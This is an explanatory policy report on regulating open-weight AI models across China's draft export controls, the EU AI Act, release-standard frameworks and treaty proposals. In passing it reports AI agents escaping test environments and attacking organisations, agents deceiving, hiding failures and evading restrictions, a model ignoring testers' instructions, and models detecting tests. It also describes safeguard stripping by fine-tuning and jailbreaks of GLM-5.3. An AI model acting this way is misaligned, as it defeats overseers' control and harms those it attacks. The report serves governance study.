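### Safety, industrial policy or retaliation

The Commerce Ministry presents the AI controls as a safety measure. It says that non-state actors or malicious entities could use some of the listed technologies to attack critical infrastructure, and that AI must remain under human control. This explains the ban on self-altering malicious code and the licences for tools that find vulnerabilities, since malicious users in any country could do harm with either.

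Worry about misuse is a much weaker explanation of the rules for large models. A developer wouldn't have to show that its model refuses to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The criteria measure size, computation and rank, which are at best rough signs of danger. A model could need a licence because it ranked in the top ten for safety. The draft also treats open release more leniently than delivery to a single customer. Officials who were mainly worried about misuse would have done the opposite, because a published copy can spread much more widely than one kept on a single company's servers.

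These rules are more consistent with industrial policy. Automatic licences for open releases would let Chinese models keep spreading abroad, while the ordinary procedure would keep unpublished weights and training methods in China unless officials approved a transfer. Similarly, the biomedical part of the draft would ban selling certain gene therapy development platforms to foreigners, but would not ban licensing them if ownership stayed in China. ChinaTalk also interprets the entries on frontier models, chips and computing clusters mainly as protection for intellectual property, and those on cyberattacks, training data and minority languages mainly as state security measures.

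*中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), a commentary in Hong Kong's 香港01, goes further and argues that China now has technologies other countries want and can use them as bargaining chips against Washington. The same catalogue has given Beijing leverage over rare earths, but it would give less over open-weight models, because a company that has downloaded K3 can run it for as long as it likes, whereas a factory must keep buying magnets. China can threaten to withhold only the next model. That would worry Japan or Malaysia, which depend on others for new base models, far more than it would worry the United States, which has stronger models of its own.

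Beijing might also use the rules to reward friendly countries. The ministry promises extra help with exports for joint projects among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed. This makes sense as diplomacy, but membership does not make a dangerous model safer.

Other commentators see the draft as retaliation. *陸收緊AI大模型技術出口 反擊美國封鎖人工智慧晶片*, a report from the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網, calls it a response to American chip controls. The ministry says the revision is routine and not aimed at any country. Ryan Etzcorn, a consultant quoted by The Straits Times, thinks it is "more than routine maintenance". The breadth of the package supports him, since the Commerce Ministry and other agencies announced new controls on drones, tunnel-boring machines and dredgers in the same week.

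The AI rules would be surprisingly mild as retaliation, though. Many American start-ups build on Chinese open weights, and Beijing could have hurt them by barring developers from publishing new ones, but it proposed automatic licences instead. Under the draft, officials could later withdraw the automatic procedure for some or all models and require an ordinary licence for each release.

The power to refuse export licences could matter for safety even if Beijing is seeking it for other reasons. Each Chinese company now decides whether to publish its models, although the government can pressure it privately. Under a licensing system, one ministry could hold back every covered model. China would need that ability if it ever agreed with other countries to keep dangerous models unpublished. The ministry says it is willing to discuss, on equal terms, the spread of AI technology and the loss of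 control over it. To use licences to keep dangerous models unpublished, it would have to add a test of what a model can do and be willing to refuse a Chinese company whose model failed.

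## The European Union: conditions for entering its market

The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious dangers, whether they keep the weights private or publish them. It applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market, including as a free download, wherever they are based. Unlike China's draft, it doesn't require developers to get permission before a release. The European Commission, the EU's executive, mostly checks compliance afterwards.

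### Duties of open and closed developers

The Act's rules for "general-purpose" models apply to models that can perform many different tasks. In practice, the European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video (*Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*). The company that develops the model and places it on the market is its provider.

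Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the paperwork if they publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly those as capable as the most advanced models.

| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
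|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inform companies that build on the model about its abilities and limits | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if the developer is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Adopt a policy for respecting copyright | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from attackers | No | No | Yes |

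The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in China's draft. The developer must notify the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that the developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation as posing systemic risk, which matters because distillation can produce a capable model with little computation. DeepSeek's rise in early 2025 prompted a review of the threshold.

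Kimi K3 probably exceeds the 10^25 FLOP threshold. By the same rule of thumb, it would reach that level after about 16 trillion tokens of training, and Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training runs used about twice that much computation. Even below the threshold, K3 might not qualify for the exemption, because Moonshot's licence requires large hosts to sign a separate agreement. Exempt developers must still publish a summary of their training content, and NVIDIA's page for K3 lists the training data as undisclosed. Unless Moonshot has published a summary elsewhere, it has not met one of the Act's simplest requirements.

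### The Code of Practice

The Act doesn't specify how to test a model or how much risk is acceptable. Much of that detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, so developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act, or show this in some other way. *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (Arab48, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. The Code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose models, while the one on safety and security applies only to those with systemic risk.

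Özcan and colleagues explain that because open-weight developers can't monitor use after release, the Code encourages them to focus on safeguards before publication, clear documentation, and warnings to companies that build on the model. The safety chapter also requires safeguards to be robust enough for the planned release method, so open-weight developers must plan for people who will try to remove them by fine-tuning. The commitment to protect the weights from theft ends when the developer publishes them.

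This standard could be demanding. For a model that could seriously help someone make a biological weapon, trained refusals wouldn't be enough, so the developer would have to remove the ability or keep the weights private. Researchers are working on ways to erase dangerous knowledge and make safeguards harder to remove, but the Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* calls these methods early-stage and doesn't assume they will stop a determined attacker.

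In practice, much depends on the developer's own judgement of what risk is acceptable. In a November open letter, reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), campaigners and researchers including Stuart Russell complained that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check developers' claims about their tests and computing use.

### When fine-tuning creates a new provider

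A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If only the developer knows that figure and the original has systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP (Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*). Fine-tuning K3 on a billion tokens would take about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, less than one five-thousandth of that limit.

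A company that exceeded the limit would have to document only its own changes. If the model had systemic risk, the company would also take on all the duties in the table's last row (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*).

The high limit makes sense for a hospital that adapts a model to summarise patient notes, but it exempts people who strip a model's safeguards, because doing so takes very little computation. The Centre for Future Generations reports that thousands of models with their safeguards removed are available on Hugging Face. The amount of computation used to change a model is a poor measure of how much more dangerous the change makes it. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) points out, so a court could apply a different limit.

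### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until a year later. It can now demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order a developer to reduce risks. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). A Commission spokesman said in September that in extreme cases the Commission can "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff shortly before these powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

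The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said about 10 companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety, while about 20 received questions on copyright and training data. She confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies (TVN24, *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). The Commission hasn't named the Chinese companies, so an open-weight developer may well be among them. A request doesn't mean the company has broken the law.

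Since then the Commission has focused on OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents escaped from test environments and attacked other organisations. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. Those cases concern models the companies ran themselves. By early December no formal proceeding, fine or market restriction over an open-weight model had become public. According to an internal document cited in MLex's *China’s DeepSeek faces EU AI Office regulatory scrutiny across range of risks*, the AI Office has been watching DeepSeek closely because of concerns about surveillance, military use and misuse.

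Open weights make the testing part of enforcement easier. The EU's Joint Research Centre is testing Chinese open-weight models on its own computers and hasn't sought special access from their developers, as LB.ua (2026) reports in *У Європі дослідники з кібербезпеки тестують китайські моделі штучного інтелекту*. The developers can still withhold their training records and their own risk assessments.

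### A developer that ignores Brussels

Suppose a company with no office or assets in the EU trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and publishes the weights. A software company in Munich downloads them, fine-tunes the model lightly and sells a customer-service assistant built on it. European companies already use foreign models in similar ways. Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen into its product-design software, and the Estonian company Floxy cut its costs by about 92 percent by moving to DeepSeek-V3, according to Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”：中国大模型将如何选择？* (2026).

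The developer has all the duties in the table's last column. It should have notified the AI Office, appointed a representative in the EU and tested the model, but it has done none of this. The Munich company's fine-tuning was far below the limit, so it hasn't become the model's provider, but it does have duties as the provider of its own product. It must tell customers they are dealing with an AI system, and it would face stricter rules from December 2027 if it adapted the assistant to screen job applicants (Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026)). If the company can't get the information the developer owes it, it can complain to the AI Office, which can use the complaint to open an inquiry (Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*).

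If a developer doesn't answer a request for information from the AI Office, that alone is grounds for a fine. For a developer with a worldwide turnover of €300 million, the maximum fine is €15 million, because that is higher than 3 percent of its turnover (€9 million). The fine would be difficult to collect, since courts don't usually enforce a foreign regulator's fines. It would matter more if the developer later wanted to open a European office or sign contracts with large European customers.

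*EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules that would give the Commission five years to fine a developer. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a total of ten years, so the developer couldn't count on the Commission running out of time.

The Commission could also order the developer to withdraw the model from the EU market. To comply, the developer would delete its download page or block European visitors, and stop selling access to European customers. The order wouldn't bind Hugging Face, because it isn't the model's provider, but it might block the page in Europe if the Commission asked.

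The Munich company would still have its copy, and an order against the developer probably wouldn't make its product illegal. National authorities, who supervise most AI products, could separately order the company to fix the assistant or stop selling it if they found it dangerous. The company might switch to another model long before that to reassure its customers. None of this would affect copies others had already downloaded.

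### Complying with the rules or excluding Europe

Supporters of EU regulation often expect it to change companies' behaviour worldwide. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called this the "Brussels effect", in which companies that want European customers follow EU rules everywhere because it is cheaper than making separate versions. Open weights could strengthen the effect, because everyone downloads the same file. If Mistral removes a dangerous ability from a model before publishing it, users in Brazil get the safer model too.

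Some evidence suggests that foreign companies follow the EU's procedures. Several American developers signed the Code, and OpenAI notified the EU under the AI Act of its models' attack on Hugging Face (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). But OpenAI and Anthropic already tested their models for dangerous abilities before the Act's duties applied, so their signatures don't show how much the Code changed their practices. Companies have complied unevenly even with simpler duties. In January 2026, Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported that several major developers were slow to disclose what they had trained on. The August questions about copyright went to companies that still hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data.

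A developer can also try to avoid the rules by excluding the EU from its licence. The Chinese technology company Tencent (2025) states that its licence for the image generator Hunyuan Image 3.0 "does not apply in the European Union, United Kingdom and South Korea". Its earlier licence for Hunyuan 3D 2.0 has the same exclusion. The AI Act probably wasn't the only reason, since Britain has no equivalent law and the Commission's criterion for general-purpose models doesn't mention generating 3D objects. Tencent may also have been worried about copyright or data protection.

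An open-weight developer loses less by excluding Europe than the seller of a closed model would, because the seller would have to turn away paying customers. Tencent only has to add a sentence to a licence, which doesn't by itself prevent a European from downloading the file. Under the Commission's guidelines, a clear exclusion also shifts the duties to any company that builds the model into a product for the EU market. If the developer in the example had excluded Europe, the Munich company would have become responsible for assessing the systemic risks of a model it hadn't trained. It would also have breached the licence, so most businesses with lawyers would choose another model.

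Many Chinese developers don't exclude Europe. Z.ai, for instance, released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which has no territorial limits. But they have shown little interest in joining European codes. About 190 organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, but Huxiu found no Chinese model developer among them. That code has little to do with dangerous capabilities, so this is only weak evidence of how these developers will treat the safety rules. They may also face conflicting demands from the EU and China, because under China's draft export controls a developer would apparently need an export licence to give the AI Office the unpublished weights of a covered model for testing.

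Mistral can't exclude its home market so easily. In October a leading German technology company said it was dropping Mistral for Chinese open models, according to LB.ua. Regulation may not have been the reason, since the Centre for Future Generations has described Mistral's models as 6 to 12 months behind the leaders and more expensive per token. But if the Commission enforced the Act against Mistral while DeepSeek ignored it, Mistral would bear the compliance costs and Europeans could still download DeepSeek's untested models.

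## Proposals for common release standards

Supporters of a common release standard want countries to keep allowing open release but to agree on when a developer may publish a model's weights. Developers everywhere, including Mistral and DeepSeek, would run similar tests before release and compare the results with a shared release threshold, which is a level of dangerous capability. Above that level, they should withhold the weights or publish them only under conditions. They could also use forms of release between open and closed, such as access for vetted researchers.

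Without a shared threshold, one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Özcan and colleagues point out that DeepSeek's open-weight R1, updated that May, scored higher on a general index of ability. Such an index is a poor guide to whether a model can help make a weapon, but outsiders couldn't run Anthropic's specific tests on R1 because Anthropic hadn't disclosed them. That summer OpenAI delayed its gpt-oss models for extra safety tests. Within weeks of their release, according to Transformer, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations.

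### Four factors and a lower threshold

The most detailed proposal is the framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026. It applies only to open-weight models whose abilities in dangerous fields approach or match the frontier. Its "red lines", outcomes that nobody should accept, come from an earlier framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The red lines include cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control over AI. "Yellow lines" are early warnings that a model is getting close to a red line.

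To judge how close a model is, a developer would consider four factors:

- Deployment environment: where people run the model, for what purpose and under whose supervision. Published weights can end up in a hospital, a bank or an unsupervised private project.
- Threat source: who or what could cause harm. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers with a single server, professional teams, and groups with resources comparable to the developer's own. A professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result, so ordinary users don't need the skill to do it themselves.
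- Enabling capability: what the model can do without safeguards, especially at the steps where an attacker would otherwise get stuck.
- Societal resilience: how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm, for example because its software is secure or its DNA suppliers screen orders for dangerous sequences. Open release can improve resilience by giving defenders better tools.

A model crosses the threshold when its environment, likely abusers and abilities together create more danger than society can absorb. The same model could therefore fail this year but pass in three years, after defences have improved, and it could pass in one country but fail in another. Tse and colleagues refer to the resilience of "the receiving society", but published weights reach every society at once. A developer that assumed China's level of cyber defence might endanger a country with much weaker defences,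 while one that assumed the weakest country's level might never publish a strong model.

Tse and colleagues would set a lower threshold for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because a closed developer's monitoring reduces the risk. Suppose a government would tolerate malicious users succeeding at a certain attack in 2 percent of attempts. If a closed service blocks 95 percent of attempts, its model could succeed in 40 percent of the unblocked ones and stay within the limit. Once somebody has removed an open-weight model's safeguards, the model itself may succeed in no more than 2 percent of attempts. The limit should arguably be lower still, since more people can try.

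Those numbers are only illustrative. The framework has no formula, and Tse and colleagues want developers to make one overall judgement instead of applying a separate test for each factor. They accept that developers will reach different conclusions about the same model depending on how much risk each will tolerate, so the framework is closer to a common procedure than a common threshold.

### Testing the worst version others could make

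Developers of closed models can test the version they will sell. Tse and colleagues say that a developer of open weights should test the most dangerous version a well-equipped group could make from them. Before training, the developer would estimate how much more dangerous the model would be without its safeguards, a difference that tends to grow with the model's size. After training, its engineers would attack the model by fine-tuning it on harmful examples, editing its weights or interfering with its internal calculations, then measure what the altered model could do. Outside auditors would need the same access, because evaluators who can only send the model questions may miss abilities that fine-tuning would bring out.

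Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained the models to perform malicious tasks under controlled conditions and concluded that they weren't substantially more dangerous than existing models. The tests were sensible, but nobody outside the company oversaw the decision to release them.

The amount of testing would depend on how the model compared with the best closed models. A model that exceeded them would need the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continued monitoring, while one well behind them would need only a simplified evaluation. Developers would repeat the relevant tests after any major change to the model's training, its tools or how they released it.

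Even a thorough developer can't foresee everything others will do with a model over several years. Frontier models also increasingly detect when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is less reassuring. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to report wider uncertainty for open-weight models than for closed ones.

### Green, yellow and red zones

The developer would use the results to place the model in one of three zones.

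| Zone | Condition | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even for versions that others have maliciously fine-tuned | Publishes the weights with documentation and watches for reports of harm |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with protective measures by the developer and hosting platforms | Releases in stages, admits only vetted researchers or approved uses, or offers the model through a service while it evaluates publication |
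| Red | The model crosses a red line | Suspends or postpones release until a new evaluation |

The yellow zone is the hardest to apply to open-weight models, because most of the measures that make a moderate danger tolerable stop working once someone downloads the weights. In effect, a developer with a yellow model has to withhold the weights, or give them only to approved users, until it can justify reclassifying the model as green.

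Better refusals alone can't justify that move, because the green zone must also cover versions of the model without them. The developer would have to make the weights less dangerous, for instance by keeping hazardous material out of the training data, or wait until society could cope better. If a model turned out to be red after publication, the developer could no longer suspend it, and Tse and colleagues would leave the response to platforms, defenders and others in the ecosystem.

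### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Tse and colleagues cite Z.ai's own GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026, three months before the framework came out. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company said it would withhold the weights for about two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards.

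Z.ai was worried about GLM-5.3's hacking skills. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent, compared with 24.4 percent for GLM-5.2 and 76.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai says in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". Z.ai had trained the model to find vulnerabilities, so it must have expected some improvement. But the model's skill at exploiting them grew more than the company intended, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

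GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its improvement came from later training. Both models would therefore fall on the same side of any threshold based on the number of weights. At about 750 billion weights, both are far below the two-trillion threshold in China's draft export controls. The framework's rule on repeating tests after a major change in training would have applied to GLM-5.3.

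Selected security partners tried GLM-5.3 first, in controlled settings. Z.ai then opened its paid service to more users, and on 28 August it put the weights on Hugging Face, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3*. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, to the best of his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying an open release. The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* quotes him as an outside researcher, but his employer later wrote the framework with Z.ai.

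The two-week delay gave defenders a head start. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* reports that Z.ai says it found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, and the projects' maintainers could start fixing them before attackers had the weights. But two weeks is not long to write every fix and for every user to install it.

The stronger safeguards seem to have achieved less. After the release, the security research firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage simulated attacks. The model completed three at least once, a record for an openly available model in Irregular's tests, and refused none of the offensive tasks. Anthropic, a competitor, found that fairly simple techniques got past the model's safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Irregular's result may be a little unfair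 to Z.ai, which designed the safeguards to allow authorised security testing, because a simulated attack may closely resemble such testing. But Z.ai admitted that it couldn't control how people modified or used the model after publication.

The release therefore fits the framework only if Z.ai had good reason to think that GLM-5.3 would be acceptably safe without its refusals. The model card reports benchmark scores but not the results of the two weeks of safety tests. Z.ai could argue that more capable hacking models already existed, since the US standards agency NIST estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading American systems. But OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models and can keep that requirement indefinitely, while Z.ai restricted access to the weights for only two weeks.

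Z.ai reserves the most sensitive cyber functions of its own service for verified users, and its licence requires certain hosting companies above a revenue threshold to pass a security review. Neither measure affects someone who runs GLM-5.3 privately, although that takes expensive hardware. Hugging Face has since recorded about 410,000 downloads of the model in a month and lists 37 compressed versions.

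### Who would set the threshold and run the tests

Under the Concordia AI and Z.ai framework, the developer tests its own model, chooses the zone and suspends its own release. In a July 2025 proposal for the Centre for Future Generations, Özcan and colleagues would give much of this work to government bodies. AI safety institutes such as Britain's would develop the thresholds and publish the testing methods, with help from specialists in biology, chemistry and infrastructure. Özcan and colleagues point to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose scientific advisory board reviews how new technology affects the chemical weapons treaty. Safety institutes could also work with intelligence agencies and turn classified findings into guidance that other countries can use.

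Developers would then match each model's openness to its test results. Most models could still be fully open. If a model exceeded the threshold but was valuable to science, credentialed researchers could download it under conditions like those of UK Biobank, which releases health data only to approved users. Others could use a sandbox, a controlled environment where they can experiment with a model without receiving its weights. The sandbox is safer because a single approved researcher could make a downloaded model public by posting the file. If no channel is safe enough, Özcan and colleagues say the developer must not release the model at all, and they accept that most of the world might then never have access to it.

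Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper, writing in The Wire China in June 2026, propose starting more modestly, with a technical working group where American and Chinese experts would meet regularly, with advice from leading developers. If that went well, the group could help write shared standards for high-risk open-weight models, and perhaps later red lines for closed models.

| | Tse and colleagues | Özcan and colleagues | Loke and Casper |
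|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the threshold | The developer, guided by published red lines | AI safety institutes, with outside specialists | The United States and China, through talks between experts |
| Who tests | The developer, with outside auditors for the strongest models | Safety institutes and developers | Researchers in any country, once the weights are public |
| What follows a failure | The developer restricts or suspends the release | Only vetted users get access, or nobody does | Left to later talks |

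None of the three proposals gives an international body the power to stop a release, but Özcan and colleagues expect voluntary standards to develop into binding laws. They would like formal international certification, of the kind the standards organisation ISO provides, but think the process is too slow for AI.

### Standards that anyone can check

Loke and Casper think open weights suit cooperation between the United States and China because neither country has to trust the other. Once a Chinese developer has published a model, American researchers can run an agreed test on its weights without inspectors or special equipment in China. Both governments also want plenty of open models, and a serious incident could turn the public in either country against such models.

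Government evaluators already do some of this work. CAISI and AISI, the American and British testing bodies, have each tested GLM-5.2, and they jointly evaluated Kimi K3 in July. In China, a leading think tank with government ties has tested 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks.

But these tests can come too late. CAISI dates the release of GLM-5.2 to 16 June 2026 and finished its assessment on 8 July. If it had found a serious danger, people would already have had three weeks to copy the model. To test a model before publication, foreign evaluators would need its private weights or access to the developer's own computers. Either would require much more trust and, for some Chinese models, might soon require an export licence.

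Later tests can still help keep developers honest. Suppose the two countries agreed on a test and Z.ai had to publish its score before each release. CAISI could repeat the test on the published weights. If the scores were very different, other countries could demand an outside test of Z.ai's next model. That threat would matter to a company planning many more releases. But the threat wouldn't help if the first false score concealed a model that could help someone make a dangerous virus.

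Choosing the tests would be difficult too. Developers can train a model to do well on a public test, and governments may refuse to share a realistic test for biological weapons because the questions themselves could help a weapon maker. Loke and Casper also warn that either side might be tempted to use safety standards against the other. Washington could fail Chinese models for commercial reasons, for example, and Beijing could do the same to American ones. If both governments published their methods, researchers elsewhere could at least check the results.

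### Loss of control and accumulating risk

Tse and colleagues don't discuss how open release might increase the risk of an AI system escaping human control. They say there is no substantial evidence that it does, and promise to add the subject if such evidence appears. A model that crossed the loss-of-control red line in the earlier framework should still fail. But the lower thresholds for open weights are based on an analysis of misuse and accidents, so a developer wouldn't know how much extra caution to apply to loss of control.

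Some evidence supports their position. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July ran on OpenAI's closed models, and The Straits Times reports no evidence that Chinese-powered agents have escaped their operators' control. But Reuters has identified at least 20 studies and evaluations in which such agents were deceptive, concealed failures or tried to get around restrictions. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after testers told it not to.

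Publishing a model's weights makes it harder to stop the model from acting against instructions, though it probably doesn't make that behavior more likely. Waiting for evidence of such behavior is risky because the evidence might come from a model that nobody can withdraw.

Danger can also build up through a series of releases that each look acceptable. If a rule lets developers publish any model that adds no more than 10 percent to the existing danger, eight successive releases could comply and together more than double the danger. Tse and colleagues recognise the problem and recommend periodic reviews of whether the threshold should change. A fixed red line would protect better because it wouldn't move each time a competitor published a stronger model. But it would be hard to persuade a developer to respect the line once an equally capable model was public.

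### Voluntary standards and developers who refuse

A voluntary standard depends on companies accepting losses that their competitors may avoid. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 when customers could already download K3, which is some evidence that a company will restrain itself. But a two-week delay costs little, and the announcement advertised the model's capabilities. Cancelling a release that a company expected to make money would be much stronger evidence.

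Z.ai helped write the framework, which gives it more reason to follow the rules, and its engineers know which tests are practical. It also agreed to a stricter threshold for its own type of product than for its closed competitors'. But the framework presents Z.ai's release as a good example and leaves open who is responsible when someone modifies published weights to cause harm, a question in which Z.ai has an obvious interest. An outside body that could examine the test results and overrule the developer would remove much of this conflict of interest.

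Governments could also turn a voluntary standard into law. A Chinese national standards committee has already called on model providers and open-source communities to write shared rules and specify prohibited uses. China could add the agreed tests to its proposed export licences, and the EU could put them in its Code of Practice. Developers then wouldn't have to satisfy two incompatible sets of rules.

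Companies elsewhere could still ignore these standards. Tse and colleagues see hosting platforms as the natural place for controls once developers no longer control their models, so Hugging Face and ModelScope could require a passing test result before listing a frontier model. A developer that refused the test would lose the easiest way to reach users, but it could still post the weights on its own website.

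## Proposals for binding international limits on AI development

Supporters of binding limits want governments to act before anyone trains a dangerous model, since nobody can publish or steal weights that don't exist. Hosting platforms can act only after the model has been trained.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make this case as a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that began with technical research on AI safety and turned towards policy in 2023 (*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, 2025). They argue that once someone has trained a dangerous system, governments have to control its use as well as the training of others like it. If the system's weights are published, controlling its use would mean supervising everyone who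 has a copy.

Their main concern is superintelligence rather than open weights. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and they think it could lead to human extinction if developers build it before learning how to control it. A treaty that prevented anyone from training such a system would also prevent anyone from publishing its weights.

### From open letters to a treaty text

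*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide limit on the computation used in training. According to the OECD, more than 200 prominent people, including former heads of state, and more than 50 organisations signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* in September 2025. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do or be used for, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". The call doesn't specify the red lines, but Wikipedia's article *Global call for AI red lines* lists possible ones, such as AI systems that copy themselves without human permission, the design of biological weapons and the use of AI in nuclear warfare.

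A month later the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. AI Safety Newsletter counted over 50,000 signatures.

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The number of signatories later reached 1,324, and Willison lists Dario Amodei of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among them. They think the world may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026) but currently "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow the whole frontier (Fortune, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but they didn't ask for a pause,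 as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes. They are particularly worried about automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors.

OpenAI and Google had joined the industry letter defending open weights days earlier. The two letters are compatible, because someone can oppose a ban on today's open models and still want a way to slow the development of much stronger ones.

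Amodei was more specific in his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed having outside evaluators work inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. The other two depend on competitors and foreign governments. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that AI leaders increasingly agree progress may have to slow, but that no company can slow down alone without losing ground to competitors.

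### A cap on training or a threat of sabotage

Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, which is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of the one in China's draft export rules. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need advance approval, and smaller runs would not. Many existing models took more computation than the cap would allow. DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit computation and leave a margin for error.

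In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that a voluntary moratorium could work. They argue that armed forces want the abilities it would forbid, such as hacking, and that each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. The paper calls a treaty without verification "toothless".

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes limiting AI development through deterrence. If one country tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first by hacking the training run and in extreme cases by attacking the data centre. The paper calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that the great powers are already close to it. This arrangement needs no treaty, but the exact limit is unclear. To reduce the danger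 of a wider war, the paper recommends that governments explain in advance how they would escalate, and that they build data centres far from cities.

| | Scher and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues | *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | "Pacing the Frontier" and Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it would limit | Training above 10^24 FLOP, and research that makes training more efficient | Any country's bid for dominance through AI; terrorists' access to chips and dangerous models | AI behaviour or uses that governments agree are unacceptable | The speed of automated AI development |
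| Who must join | The United States and China first, then as many countries as possible | Nobody, since each country acts in its own defence | Governments generally | The United States, then other countries |
| Who inspects | American and Chinese inspectors, a joint technical body and intelligence agencies | Each country's intelligence agencies | An independent organisation | Undecided, though Amodei wants outside evaluators inside companies |
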